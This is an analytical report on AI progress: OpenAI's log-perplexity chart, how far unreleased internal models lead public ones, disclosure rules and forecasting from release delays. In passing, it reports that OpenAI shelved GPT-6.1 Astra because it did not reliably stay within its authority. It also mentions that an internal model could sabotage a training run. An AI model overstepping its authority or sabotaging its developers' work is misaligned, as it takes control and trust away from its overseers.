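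The acceleration in finished models has been much smaller than the sevenfold acceleration in pretraining. OpenAI's models improved on the index about 1.6 times as fast between GPT-5 and Astra as between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Pretraining contributed little to the earlier gains, so even a large speed-up in it raises the overall rate by much less. The steep part of the chart also covers only the last seven of the 13 months before Astra.

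### Doubts about OpenAI's chart

Pachocki lists several weaknesses of the measure, including that it leaves out gains from reasoning. Another is that nobody knows the minimum possible score. Even an ideal model would score above 0, because code is never completely predictable; a programmer could have chosen a different variable name, for example. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would remove 18% of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.3, but 35% if it were 0.6. Readers can't tell from the chart alone which is closer to the truth, and as models approach the minimum, a fall of a given size will represent a larger improvement.

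The test text is also narrow. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own codebase, which outsiders can't inspect. A developer that trains on more code, or on code more like its own, will get a better score on such a test even if the model hasn't improved at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of a measure of this kind. In small training runs with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters as much at OpenAI, changes in its training data probably account for a good part of the fall in log-perplexity. Some of those changes may have improved the model generally, and others may only have made it more familiar with code.

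PYMNTS reported that researchers at Google DeepMind raised a simpler objection, that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate. That is true, but it matters more when using log-perplexity to choose a product than when comparing successive base models from one company.

Mowshowitz mentions a technical problem with the early part of the chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a piece of code into 300 tokens and the model's average error per token is 0.90, for a total of 270. If the new one divides the same code into 270 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, and the model looks worse even though it predicts the code equally well.

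If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart may understate the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make the slow years look slower than they were and the later acceleration look larger. It wouldn't explain why the scores fell so quickly in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the error by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which would allow comparisons across tokenizers.

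Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small. A small sample makes every score less certain, but OpenAI tested all the models on the same text, so an unusually easy passage lowers the scores of old and new models alike. Chance could easily reverse the order of two similar models, but it is unlikely to have caused a decline that continues from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2.

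A bias that grows with newer models is more plausible, for example if OpenAI's later training data resembled its own code more closely. Microsoft provided a partial check by testing one of its own base models, MAI-2 Base, on the same text with OpenAI's permission. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and scored 0.819, which Suleyman described as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low scores aren't peculiar to OpenAI's training. However, Microsoft ran the test itself, and a result from one model isn't enough to confirm the shape of a curve.

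If the acceleration is real, how long it lasts depends on its cause. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) gives a more specific version of this explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all that work together and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime.

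METR's two lines are compatible with this. Averaged from the start of 2023 to November 2026, they show log-perplexity falling by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. If gw is right, the steep decline comes partly from a backlog, and log-perplexity should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If AI systems are now doing much of the research, the decline should stay steep or become steeper. Nine months of releases are too few to tell which is happening, and OpenAI's own account is consistent with some of both.

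## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

Nearly all of these scores are for models that customers can use. The company's staff often have a stronger one, because the company has to test a model, build safeguards for it and prepare to serve it before release. The company can also run a model internally that is too expensive for ChatGPT, because far fewer people use it.

Internal models also have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that developers often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some internal models can also edit experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Staff may therefore be ahead of the public because they have a newer model or the same model with fewer limits.

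### Unreleased or internally deployed

A company may have unreleased models that researchers are still testing and nobody relies on for work. But Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Companies also use released products internally, for example by giving a commercially available coding assistant access to their own code.

Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition but add that the system must be doing real work, which excludes tools still being built.

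*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for tasks that shape the developer's own AI research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems that train them. The definition deliberately leaves out the word "exclusively", so it includes models that customers can also use.

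Under the first two definitions, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed on 7 April, when Anthropic gave it to outside partners. Under the third, it remained internally deployed for as long as Anthropic used it for such work. The first two definitions are useful for examining what the public doesn't yet have. The third, from Charnock and colleagues, is better for assessing risk, because a model that could sabotage a training run could still do so after it goes on sale.

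### The lags on record

A model's release lag begins with its first internal use. Developers rarely publish that date, so the table uses the earliest usable starting points on record.

| Model | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes training, August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months |
| o3 | OpenAI shows an early version, 20 December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
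| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic opens an early version to staff widely, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners get access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Staff get Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Outsiders know of it as "Spud", around March 2026 | Release to paying subscribers, 23 April 2026 | Some weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI starts showing it to the US government, late May 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | About six weeks |
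| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI publicly discusses its cyber risk, 7 August 2026 | Rollout begins, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

No row in the table measures the full release lag of a single model. The Mythos Preview row runs from internal use to a restricted preview rather than general availability. The Fable 5 row ends with general availability but starts with an older model of the same class, so it measures how long the public waited for something comparable to what Anthropic's staff already had. o3 and the last three models in the table existed before their starting dates, so their release lags were probably longer than those listed.

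The intervals shrink from about seven months for GPT-4 to less than one for Astra, but this is not good evidence of a trend. GPT-4's interval starts at the end of training, while Astra's starts with a public statement that OpenAI made after it had begun evaluating the model. If OpenAI finished training Astra in the spring, Astra's interval measured from the end of training could be nearly as long as GPT-4's.

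The selection of models is also biased. Several of these dates are public only because a model was unusually dangerous or the government got involved, and a model that went on sale after two uneventful weeks of staff use would probably not appear in the table. The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, whose lag has no end date because OpenAI shelved it before release. Leaving out such models makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

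### Turning a lag into a capability gap

A lag can be converted into a rough difference in ability:

average gap = rate of improvement × average lag

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag between internal use and release corresponds to 3.75 points, more than the 2.9 points between o3 and GPT-5. The 105 days between staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 correspond to 4.3 points.

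The formula gives an average because new models arrive in steps. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 3.75 points better than the last, and releases it after staff have used it for two months. Staff then have a lead of 3.75 points for two months out of every three and no lead for the third, which averages 2.5 points.

A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap. Before progress sped up in April 2024, the top score rose by roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release amounted to about 4.6 points of progress, slightly more than 105 days would at the current rate.

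The calculation can be wrong in either direction. Early internal versions are often weaker than the model customers eventually get, in which case the lag exaggerates the gap. Safeguards make the lag understate the gap, because they can keep some abilities from the public even after release. For example, after Astra's launch, selected testers still had cyber abilities that ordinary customers lacked.

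A delay of even a few months between internal use and public release can change which company is ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Suppose company A's public model is two months ahead of company B's, but A releases models after one month of internal use and B after four. B's best internal model is then a month ahead of A's, even though A leads in public rankings.

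### What the gap means in working time

METR's time horizons can express the gap in working time. To estimate them, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its results:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half.

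A model with a four-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 would succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 48 minutes, so it would still be far from reliable on four-hour tasks. The model may finish a task much faster than a person would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. That is almost six doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. In the same table, horizons doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Two months later METR published a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

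Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four. At that rate, a four-month lag before release would give staff a model that could handle tasks twice as long as the public's could. With the same lag, the tasks would be about 2.5 times as long if horizons doubled every 89 days, and about 1.5 times as long if they doubled every 196 days.

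The index yields a similar estimate. At 15 points a year, it rises five points in four months, or about one doubling by the five-point rule. The two methods are not independent, because that rule comes from METR's own data.

METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks long enough to make the model fail. Without them, the estimate relies on extending the curve beyond the data.

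For example, suppose a strong model attempts 20 eight-hour tasks, the longest in the test, and b is again 0.6. If it completes 18, the formula gives a horizon of about 101 hours, and if it completes 17, about 59 hours. One more failure lowers the estimate by about 42 hours, so METR can be fairly confident that such a model has a long horizon without knowing how long.

The gap between unreleased and public models is hardest to measure for the strongest models, where it matters most. Unreleased models are likely to be the strongest, and current tasks can give only a lower limit on their abilities.

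### Direct sightings of unreleased models

The best outside measurement of an unreleased model is METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

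Going from 12 hours to 16 is 0.4 of a doubling, or a lead of about seven weeks if horizons double every four months. Since 16 hours is a lower limit, the real lead may have been much longer. An evaluator can also know about an unreleased model for weeks without being able to tell anyone. METR added this result to its chart on 8 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These are a different kind of evidence because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Many of the manuscripts also include a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof that solves a previously unsolved problem is strong evidence that the model can do something new.

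The Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

The manuscripts can't show how far the model was ahead of public ones. To measure that, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same problems and the same amount of computing, and count how many it solved. It would also help to know how many problems the unreleased model failed. OpenAI chose mathematics, where its model did well, so even a large lead there might not extend to other work.

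Anthropic has made a similar claim. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The proof is a remarkable result if it is correct, but one problem is little evidence of what the model would do for an ordinary customer.

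The third sighting is on the log-perplexity chart that OpenAI published in November, which included one unreleased model. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this model. The chart shows that OpenAI had a base model that predicted the test text better than any model it sold, but not whether OpenAI had finished post-training it, whether staff were using it, or whether OpenAI could serve it at a reasonable price.

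OpenAI also disclosed that its "groundbreaking results" in mathematics began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Microsoft's test suggests that the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was near 0.82. At the rate METR fitted for 2026, OpenAI's public models would reach 0.76 in late November, which gives a rough estimate of four and a half months for the unreleased model's lead over Sol.

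OpenAI was claiming mathematical results from an unreleased model in September. If that was the 0.76 model, OpenAI had it at least two months before the trend in public models would have reached the same point. This estimate depends on Microsoft's comparison and a line fitted to very few releases, so it could easily be wrong by a month or two. Still, a lead of two months or more is consistent with the lags in the table.

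Mills's sources describe a wider gap. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her about unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, and many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some of her sources had direct knowledge, but she doesn't name them. She also reports no test scores that would show how much more powerful the models are, and people who want a company to slow down have a reason to emphasise how strong its models are. The article is good evidence that better models exist and that staff are arguing about them, but not that the gap is a year rather than three months.

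### Will the best research models stay internal?

A lag can only be measured for models that are eventually released. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, most of them from leading AI companies or universities. They asked whether companies would sell models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more mixed answers, and three of them thought it would vary by company.

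In a separate count, the paper reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. They could do so and still sell some of these models.

The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through referrals or professional contacts. The researchers also used Claude to sort the interviews into categories. The reasons people gave are therefore more useful than the percentages.

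Participants in 12 interviews argued that selling a research-capable model would help competitors catch up. In ten interviews, participants pointed out that chips used to serve customers can't speed up the company's own research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, selling the computing to customers would make sense only if they paid at least ten times its cost. Participants in six interviews mentioned security or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities.

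The main counterargument was money, which also came up in ten interviews. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, adding that companies need to show investors growing revenue. Anthropic has since confirmed part of this. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". Participants in seven interviews thought governments might stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves.

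Field and colleagues also heard that insiders leak and that companies like to boast. Unlike the need for revenue, leaking and boasting spread information about a model without giving anyone access to it. Mills's article came from leaks, and OpenAI used the 722 manuscripts to show what its model could do, but outsiders still couldn't use the unreleased models.

Events since the interviews fit the mixed answers best. Anthropic and OpenAI sold powerful research and coding models in 2026, but withheld others and restricted some abilities of the ones they sold. One participant had predicted that a company would train a large model, keep it in-house, and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. If that becomes normal, public models could improve steadily without ever catching up to unreleased ones.

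### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use and send the state a summary of their assessments every quarter. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects covered employees who raise concerns. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't learn from them what models a company has.

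Quarterly reporting also means that regulators may not learn about a model before the public does. Suppose a company starts using a model at a random point in a 91-day quarter and announces it 42 days later, the same gap as for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The chance that a quarterly deadline falls between the two dates is 42 ÷ 91, or 46%. More than half the time, the state would first hear about the model from the public announcement, unless the company volunteered the information.

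In the European Union, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research. The accompanying Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a general-purpose model when the developer places it on the market. It must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. A regulator may therefore learn a good deal about internal use, but only once the model is on the market. If a model is never placed on the market, Kwon and Casper write, the main document is the company's high-level safety framework.

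Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules, the first of which is unclear scope. SB 53 depends on whether a company uses a model "extensively" but doesn't define the word. In Europe, a company could argue that a system doing its everyday engineering falls under the research exemption.

They also argue that the rules suit products with fixed versions, while an internal model can change every week. SB 53 doesn't specify which changes require an update between reports, and in Europe the developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter. Regulators also depend on the companies for information. Officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists, and SB 53 provides no independent way to check what a company reports.

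Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures. A developer would state how its internal models relate to its public ones, how their abilities differ, how they score on a few benchmarks of AI research, and what share of its internal computing they use. It would update the scores after each major change or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The benchmark scores would be the most useful for measuring the gap because they would replace the lag calculation with a direct comparison.

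The main objection is that rivals could use the reports to learn about a new training run long before release. If the reports showed that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research, others might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies could publish summaries and give the details only to regulators or trusted auditors. That would help officials more than the public, who would still have to trust someone else's account.

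Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos Preview while it was unavailable to the public, and reported that staff who used it were on average four times as productive. But a company can stop disclosing at any time, or publish only the results that help it.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a limit on how Anthropic uses its new models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

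The rule is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one, which then does the same thing faster. A fixed wait has more effect as generations get shorter. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so two extra weeks per generation would have slowed progress only moderately. If AI research became so fast that a generation took ten days, the wait would lengthen that to 24 days. However fast the research became, Anthropic could complete at most 26 generations a year.

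Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That would limit a company to four to six model generations a year, close to Anthropic's current release pace. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes Anthropic's own shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that the company may lengthen it.

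Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, so a 14-day wait that starts only when training ends could miss the period when a model first becomes useful. To be effective, the rule has to cover unfinished checkpoints too. Anthropic can still use its previous model for research during the wait.

The wait does not prevent a release or other internal uses, so customers could even use a model for AI research before Anthropic's own researchers do. That is unlikely at the moment because testing takes longer than two weeks and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. It has also postponed the full internal deployment of one such model, which Amodei did not name.

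Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a broader law that Amodei has proposed. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or deploying it internally, and regulators could block either step. Unlike under Europe's system of model reports, the first check would come before staff start using the model. For now the 14-day rule is voluntary. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so at least one outside organisation may be able to check whether the company follows the rule.

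## What release dates and delays tell forecasters

A launch can slip because the model has turned out badly, but chip shortages, integration problems, safety tests and government reviews delay good models too. How much a forecaster can learn from a delay therefore depends on how much more often weak models are late than good ones. Many people treat the delay itself as evidence of a bad model, because few outsiders ever test a model before its release.

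### Weighing a delay

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

P(weak | late) = P(late | weak) × P(weak) ÷ P(late)

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a coming flagship is weak, meaning well short of what its developer intended. Suppose also that 60% of weak models come out late, as do 40% of the others. Out of 100 such models, 30 are weak, and 18 of those are late. Of the other 70, 28 are late. So 18 of the 46 late models are weak, or 39%. The delay has raised the forecaster's estimate by only nine percentage points. An on-time release would have lowered it to 22%.

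Only the ratio between the two rates matters. If 90% of weak models and 60% of the others were late, delays would be much more common, but the answer would still be 39%.

Forecasters usually know more about a delay than that it happened. Every row of the table starts from the same 30%, and the table's rates are also invented.

| What the forecaster learns | How often this happens if the model is weak | If it is not weak | Chance that it is weak |
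|---|---|---|---|
| The launch is late, for no known reason | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| It is late, and an outside cause would have delayed almost any model | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| It is late, although rivals have just released strong models | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| The developer releases it under a lesser name | 25% | 5% | 68% |
| The developer cancels it | 30% | 5% | 72% |

The US government's request for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 belongs in the second row, since it had little to do with how good the model was. The third row is based on the assumption that a company with a good model would hurry to answer its rivals. But a rival's launch can also raise the standard and make a model that seemed fine in spring look weak by summer.

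The last row may exaggerate how much a forecaster can learn from a cancellation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authority, which is different from lacking ability. If developers cancel 15% of their capable models for reasons like that, the chance that a cancelled model is weak drops from 72% to 46%.

A company's explanation for a delay is useful only if the company would have said something else had the facts been different. Altman attributed GPT-5's delay to high demand and an ambitious product, but a company could give those reasons whether its model was weak or strong, so they shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate of GPT-5 much. An embarrassing explanation is more believable because a company has less reason to invent one.

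Forecasters can easily give repeated delays too much weight. If each delay is 1.5 times as likely for a weak model as for a strong one, three independent delays would raise the estimated probability that the model is weak from 30% to 59%. But a company that lacks chips in June probably still lacks them in September, so a forecaster can learn much less from the second delay than from the first.

### Orion and the scaling wall

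In late 2024, several news reports described OpenAI's next big model as late and over budget. According to Nolan, the reports started a debate in Silicon Valley about whether scaling, or improving models with more data and computing, had reached its limit. Altman publicly rejected the idea that progress had stalled. When OpenAI published its roadmap in February 2025, Marcus took the other side, writing that "pure scaling of data and compute didn't even get us to GPT-5".

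The reports about the model were mostly accurate. The Information later reported that OpenAI had intended Orion to become GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5 because it fell short. In the table above, a lesser name is much stronger evidence than a delay. The model was also expensive to serve and worse than o1 at most reasoning problems.

AI progress in general was not stalling in late 2024, when people were debating whether it had hit a wall. According to Epoch AI's later measurement, the best score on its index had begun rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, more than half a year before the debate. OpenAI showed o3 that December, while the debate was still going on. The delay concerned one large pretraining run, and most of the improvement was coming from reasoning models.

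It took much longer to judge whether pretraining had reached a ceiling. OpenAI did not publish its log-perplexity chart until November 2026. The chart puts GPT-4.5 at 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. So Orion had disappointed as a product even though its base model was the best OpenAI had released.

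Someone who had seen the chart a year earlier might well have disagreed with Raschka. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored close to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The models in between mostly had weaker base models, including GPT-5.2, which was close to GPT-4. The steep improvement in 2026 is good evidence that OpenAI had not reached a ceiling, although its releases made it look that way for most of 2025.

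Marcus was partly right about GPT-5, whose advantage over GPT-4o came mostly from post-training and longer reasoning. His wider claim, that scaling would also fail to produce GPT-6, is harder to settle because OpenAI hasn't published enough to show what more computing power alone would have achieved.

### Behemoth

In April 2025, the month of Altman's change of plans, Meta made what looked like a very similar move by releasing smaller Llama 4 models before the largest one, Behemoth. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) reports that Meta first moved Behemoth's release to June and then, according to the Wall Street Journal, to "fall or later".

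OpenAI and Meta both postponed their flagships and released smaller models first, and forecasters could not have told from that sequence alone which flagship would arrive. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Meta did not release Behemoth that autumn, and its next flagship, in April 2026, was a new model called Muse Spark.

The reported reasons were a better guide. Altman cited a better product and high demand. The Journal reported that Meta's engineers had struggled to improve Behemoth substantially, and that people inside the company were worried about its investment in AI. Meta had no wish to publicize either fact, which made them more credible than an official explanation. Fortune also pointed out that Meta could release Behemoth sooner by limiting its capabilities, so an earlier launch would not have proved that the original plan had worked.

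Behemoth is the clearest case in which people were right to take a delay as a sign of weakness. But Meta did not stay behind. By August 2026, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis was placing Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 ahead of Google's Gemini models, using the Artificial Analysis index.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it didn't. 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, says the model appeared in July on Arena, a website where people compare models. According to one user, it disappeared after 30 minutes, when he had run only one drawing test. This suggests that Google had a working model and that the delay came after training.

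On 11 August, the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) carried a report by SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model and could start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis ranked Google eighth among AI developers at the time. Pichai had recently told investors that he was confident in Gemini's position.

SemiAnalysis was right about both. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and confirmed that it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. Argon was larger than the earlier Pro models. Moon's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (2026) says Google trained it to be highly capable in office work, cyber defence and creative writing. Google said Argon was comparable to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on key tests. By Google's figures, it led on several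 benchmarks but trailed on others, including two of the four for coding.

In August a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from the missed release date that Gemini 3.5 Pro was not good enough to compete, but predicting that Google would remain in eighth place would have been a serious mistake. Subscribers got Argon, a Gemini 4 model, in mid-October, about three and a half months after the date Pichai had given for 3.5 Pro. In November another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

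Even the conclusion about 3.5 Pro is uncertain because nobody outside Google tested the model properly. The Business Times also reports that Google reorganised DeepMind during those months, that its founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive, and that several Gemini leaders left. This upheaval could have delayed a good model or been a reaction to a bad one, so it is weak evidence about the model's quality.

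### Grok 5

Elon Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, has postponed Grok 5 more than once. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* reproduces his 7 August 2025 post promising the model before the end of the year and saying it would be "crushingly good". In November he changed the target to the first quarter of 2026. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* noted that the model still had no release date around the time of SpaceX's stock-market listing in summer 2026. Grok 4 was then almost a year old and ranked below models from more than ten competitors.

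One company's delay is poor evidence of a limit on the whole field. R&D World, a trade magazine, suggested that the first delay could mark the peak of an era of "Naïve Scaling", arguing that adding computing and data was bringing smaller returns on reasoning tests and that the leading models were converging. But if the whole field had reached a limit, other developers' models should also have stopped improving. OpenAI's models gained 17 points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and most of that period came after Musk's first deadline.

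xAI didn't stand still either. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which it called its smartest model yet, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk compared it to Anthropic's Opus models. A forecaster who waited for Grok 5 would have missed that improvement.

When asked on 10 November how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He added that Grok 5 should be better than Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months". His admission about Grok 4.8 is fairly strong evidence because it makes his own product look worse. His forecast about Grok 5 is weaker evidence because he had already failed to keep similar promises.

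Musk also said that progress on Grok 4.8 was slow because xAI had rewritten its software for reinforcement learning and for serving models, "which took some extra time", and had needed to clean up its fine-tuning data, according to the post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. Neither reason involves a scaling limit. Such work could well delay Grok 5 too, but it can't explain why Musk missed the end-of-2025 deadline unless it had begun by then.

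### What a handful of cases can show

The table adds three delays from earlier sections to these four.

| Delayed model | What followed | Was it weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | OpenAI sold it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | Yes, for its cost |
| Behemoth | Meta released Muse Spark instead, in April 2026 | Probably |
| GPT-5, after April 2025 | Led Epoch AI's index on release in August | No |
| DeepSeek's successor to V3 and R1 | V4-Pro, in April 2026, scored 3 index points above V3.2 | Unclear |
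| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google dropped it and released Gemini 4 in the autumn | Probably, compared with rivals |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | No sign of it; it failed on behaviour |
| Grok 5 | Still unreleased in November 2026 | Unknown |

Three of the seven were weak or probably weak, which is close to the 39% in the invented example only by coincidence. These cases aren't enough to calculate the ratio used in Bayes' rule, which also requires a list of models that came out on time and a judgement of how many of those were weak. Some on-time models also disappoint, or are hardly better than the ones they replace.

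Weak models are also overrepresented among the delays that become public. Outsiders hear about a delay if the company had announced a date or if someone leaks the news, and unhappy employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Suppose the press learns of 80% of delays to weak models but only 40% of delays to others. Of the 46 late models in the earlier example, the public would then hear about roughly 14 weak ones and 11 others. Weak models would make up about 56% of the known delays, compared with 39% of all delays.

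The cases suggest caution in drawing conclusions from a delay. Orion, Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro all fell short of their developers' hopes, but OpenAI, Meta and Google each released a much stronger model within a year of the disappointing news, and the field kept improving.

### Forecasting the date itself

Some forecasters only want to know when a model will arrive. GPT-5 is a good test case because people spent more than two years guessing its release date. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training it and would not for some time. OpenAI applied for a trademark on the name that July, 751 days before the launch, and Altman confirmed in November that the company was working on the model.

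None of this would have helped anyone pick the right month. Altman's "weeks / months" in February 2025, 176 days before the launch, would not have helped either, and his "few months" in April was correct but vague. Press reports based on unnamed sources first narrowed the launch to August on 24 July 2025, two weeks ahead. Many people must know a date by that stage, including business partners and the staff who prepare the announcement, so leaks become more common and more accurate.

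Developers' own promises show a similar pattern. Short-range promises are more reliable, but developers still miss some. In early 2025 OpenAI met its short-range dates for o3-mini, for o3 and o4-mini, and for giving Plus subscribers GPT-4.5, but it did not keep to its December plan to release the full o3 shortly after January. Pichai missed a date that was only weeks away, and Musk missed two that were up to five months away.

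Forecasters can adjust a company's estimates for its record of delays. Musk first allowed at most 146 days for Grok 5, but 460 days had passed when he made his November 2026 forecast. If his latest estimate of two to three months is too short by the same factor, Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 between May and August 2027. One late model is far too little evidence to establish the factor, but the adjusted range is still a better starting point than Musk's own estimate. The range could also be too early, since Grok 5 had still not come out after 460 days.

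### How release dates bend a trend line

Forecasters also plot progress by release date, as METR does with its time horizons. Epoch AI's table likewise gives each model a single date, such as 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, the day Google released the preview. This is sensible because release dates are public and training end dates usually aren't. But it can distort the apparent rate of progress when the time between the end of training and release changes.

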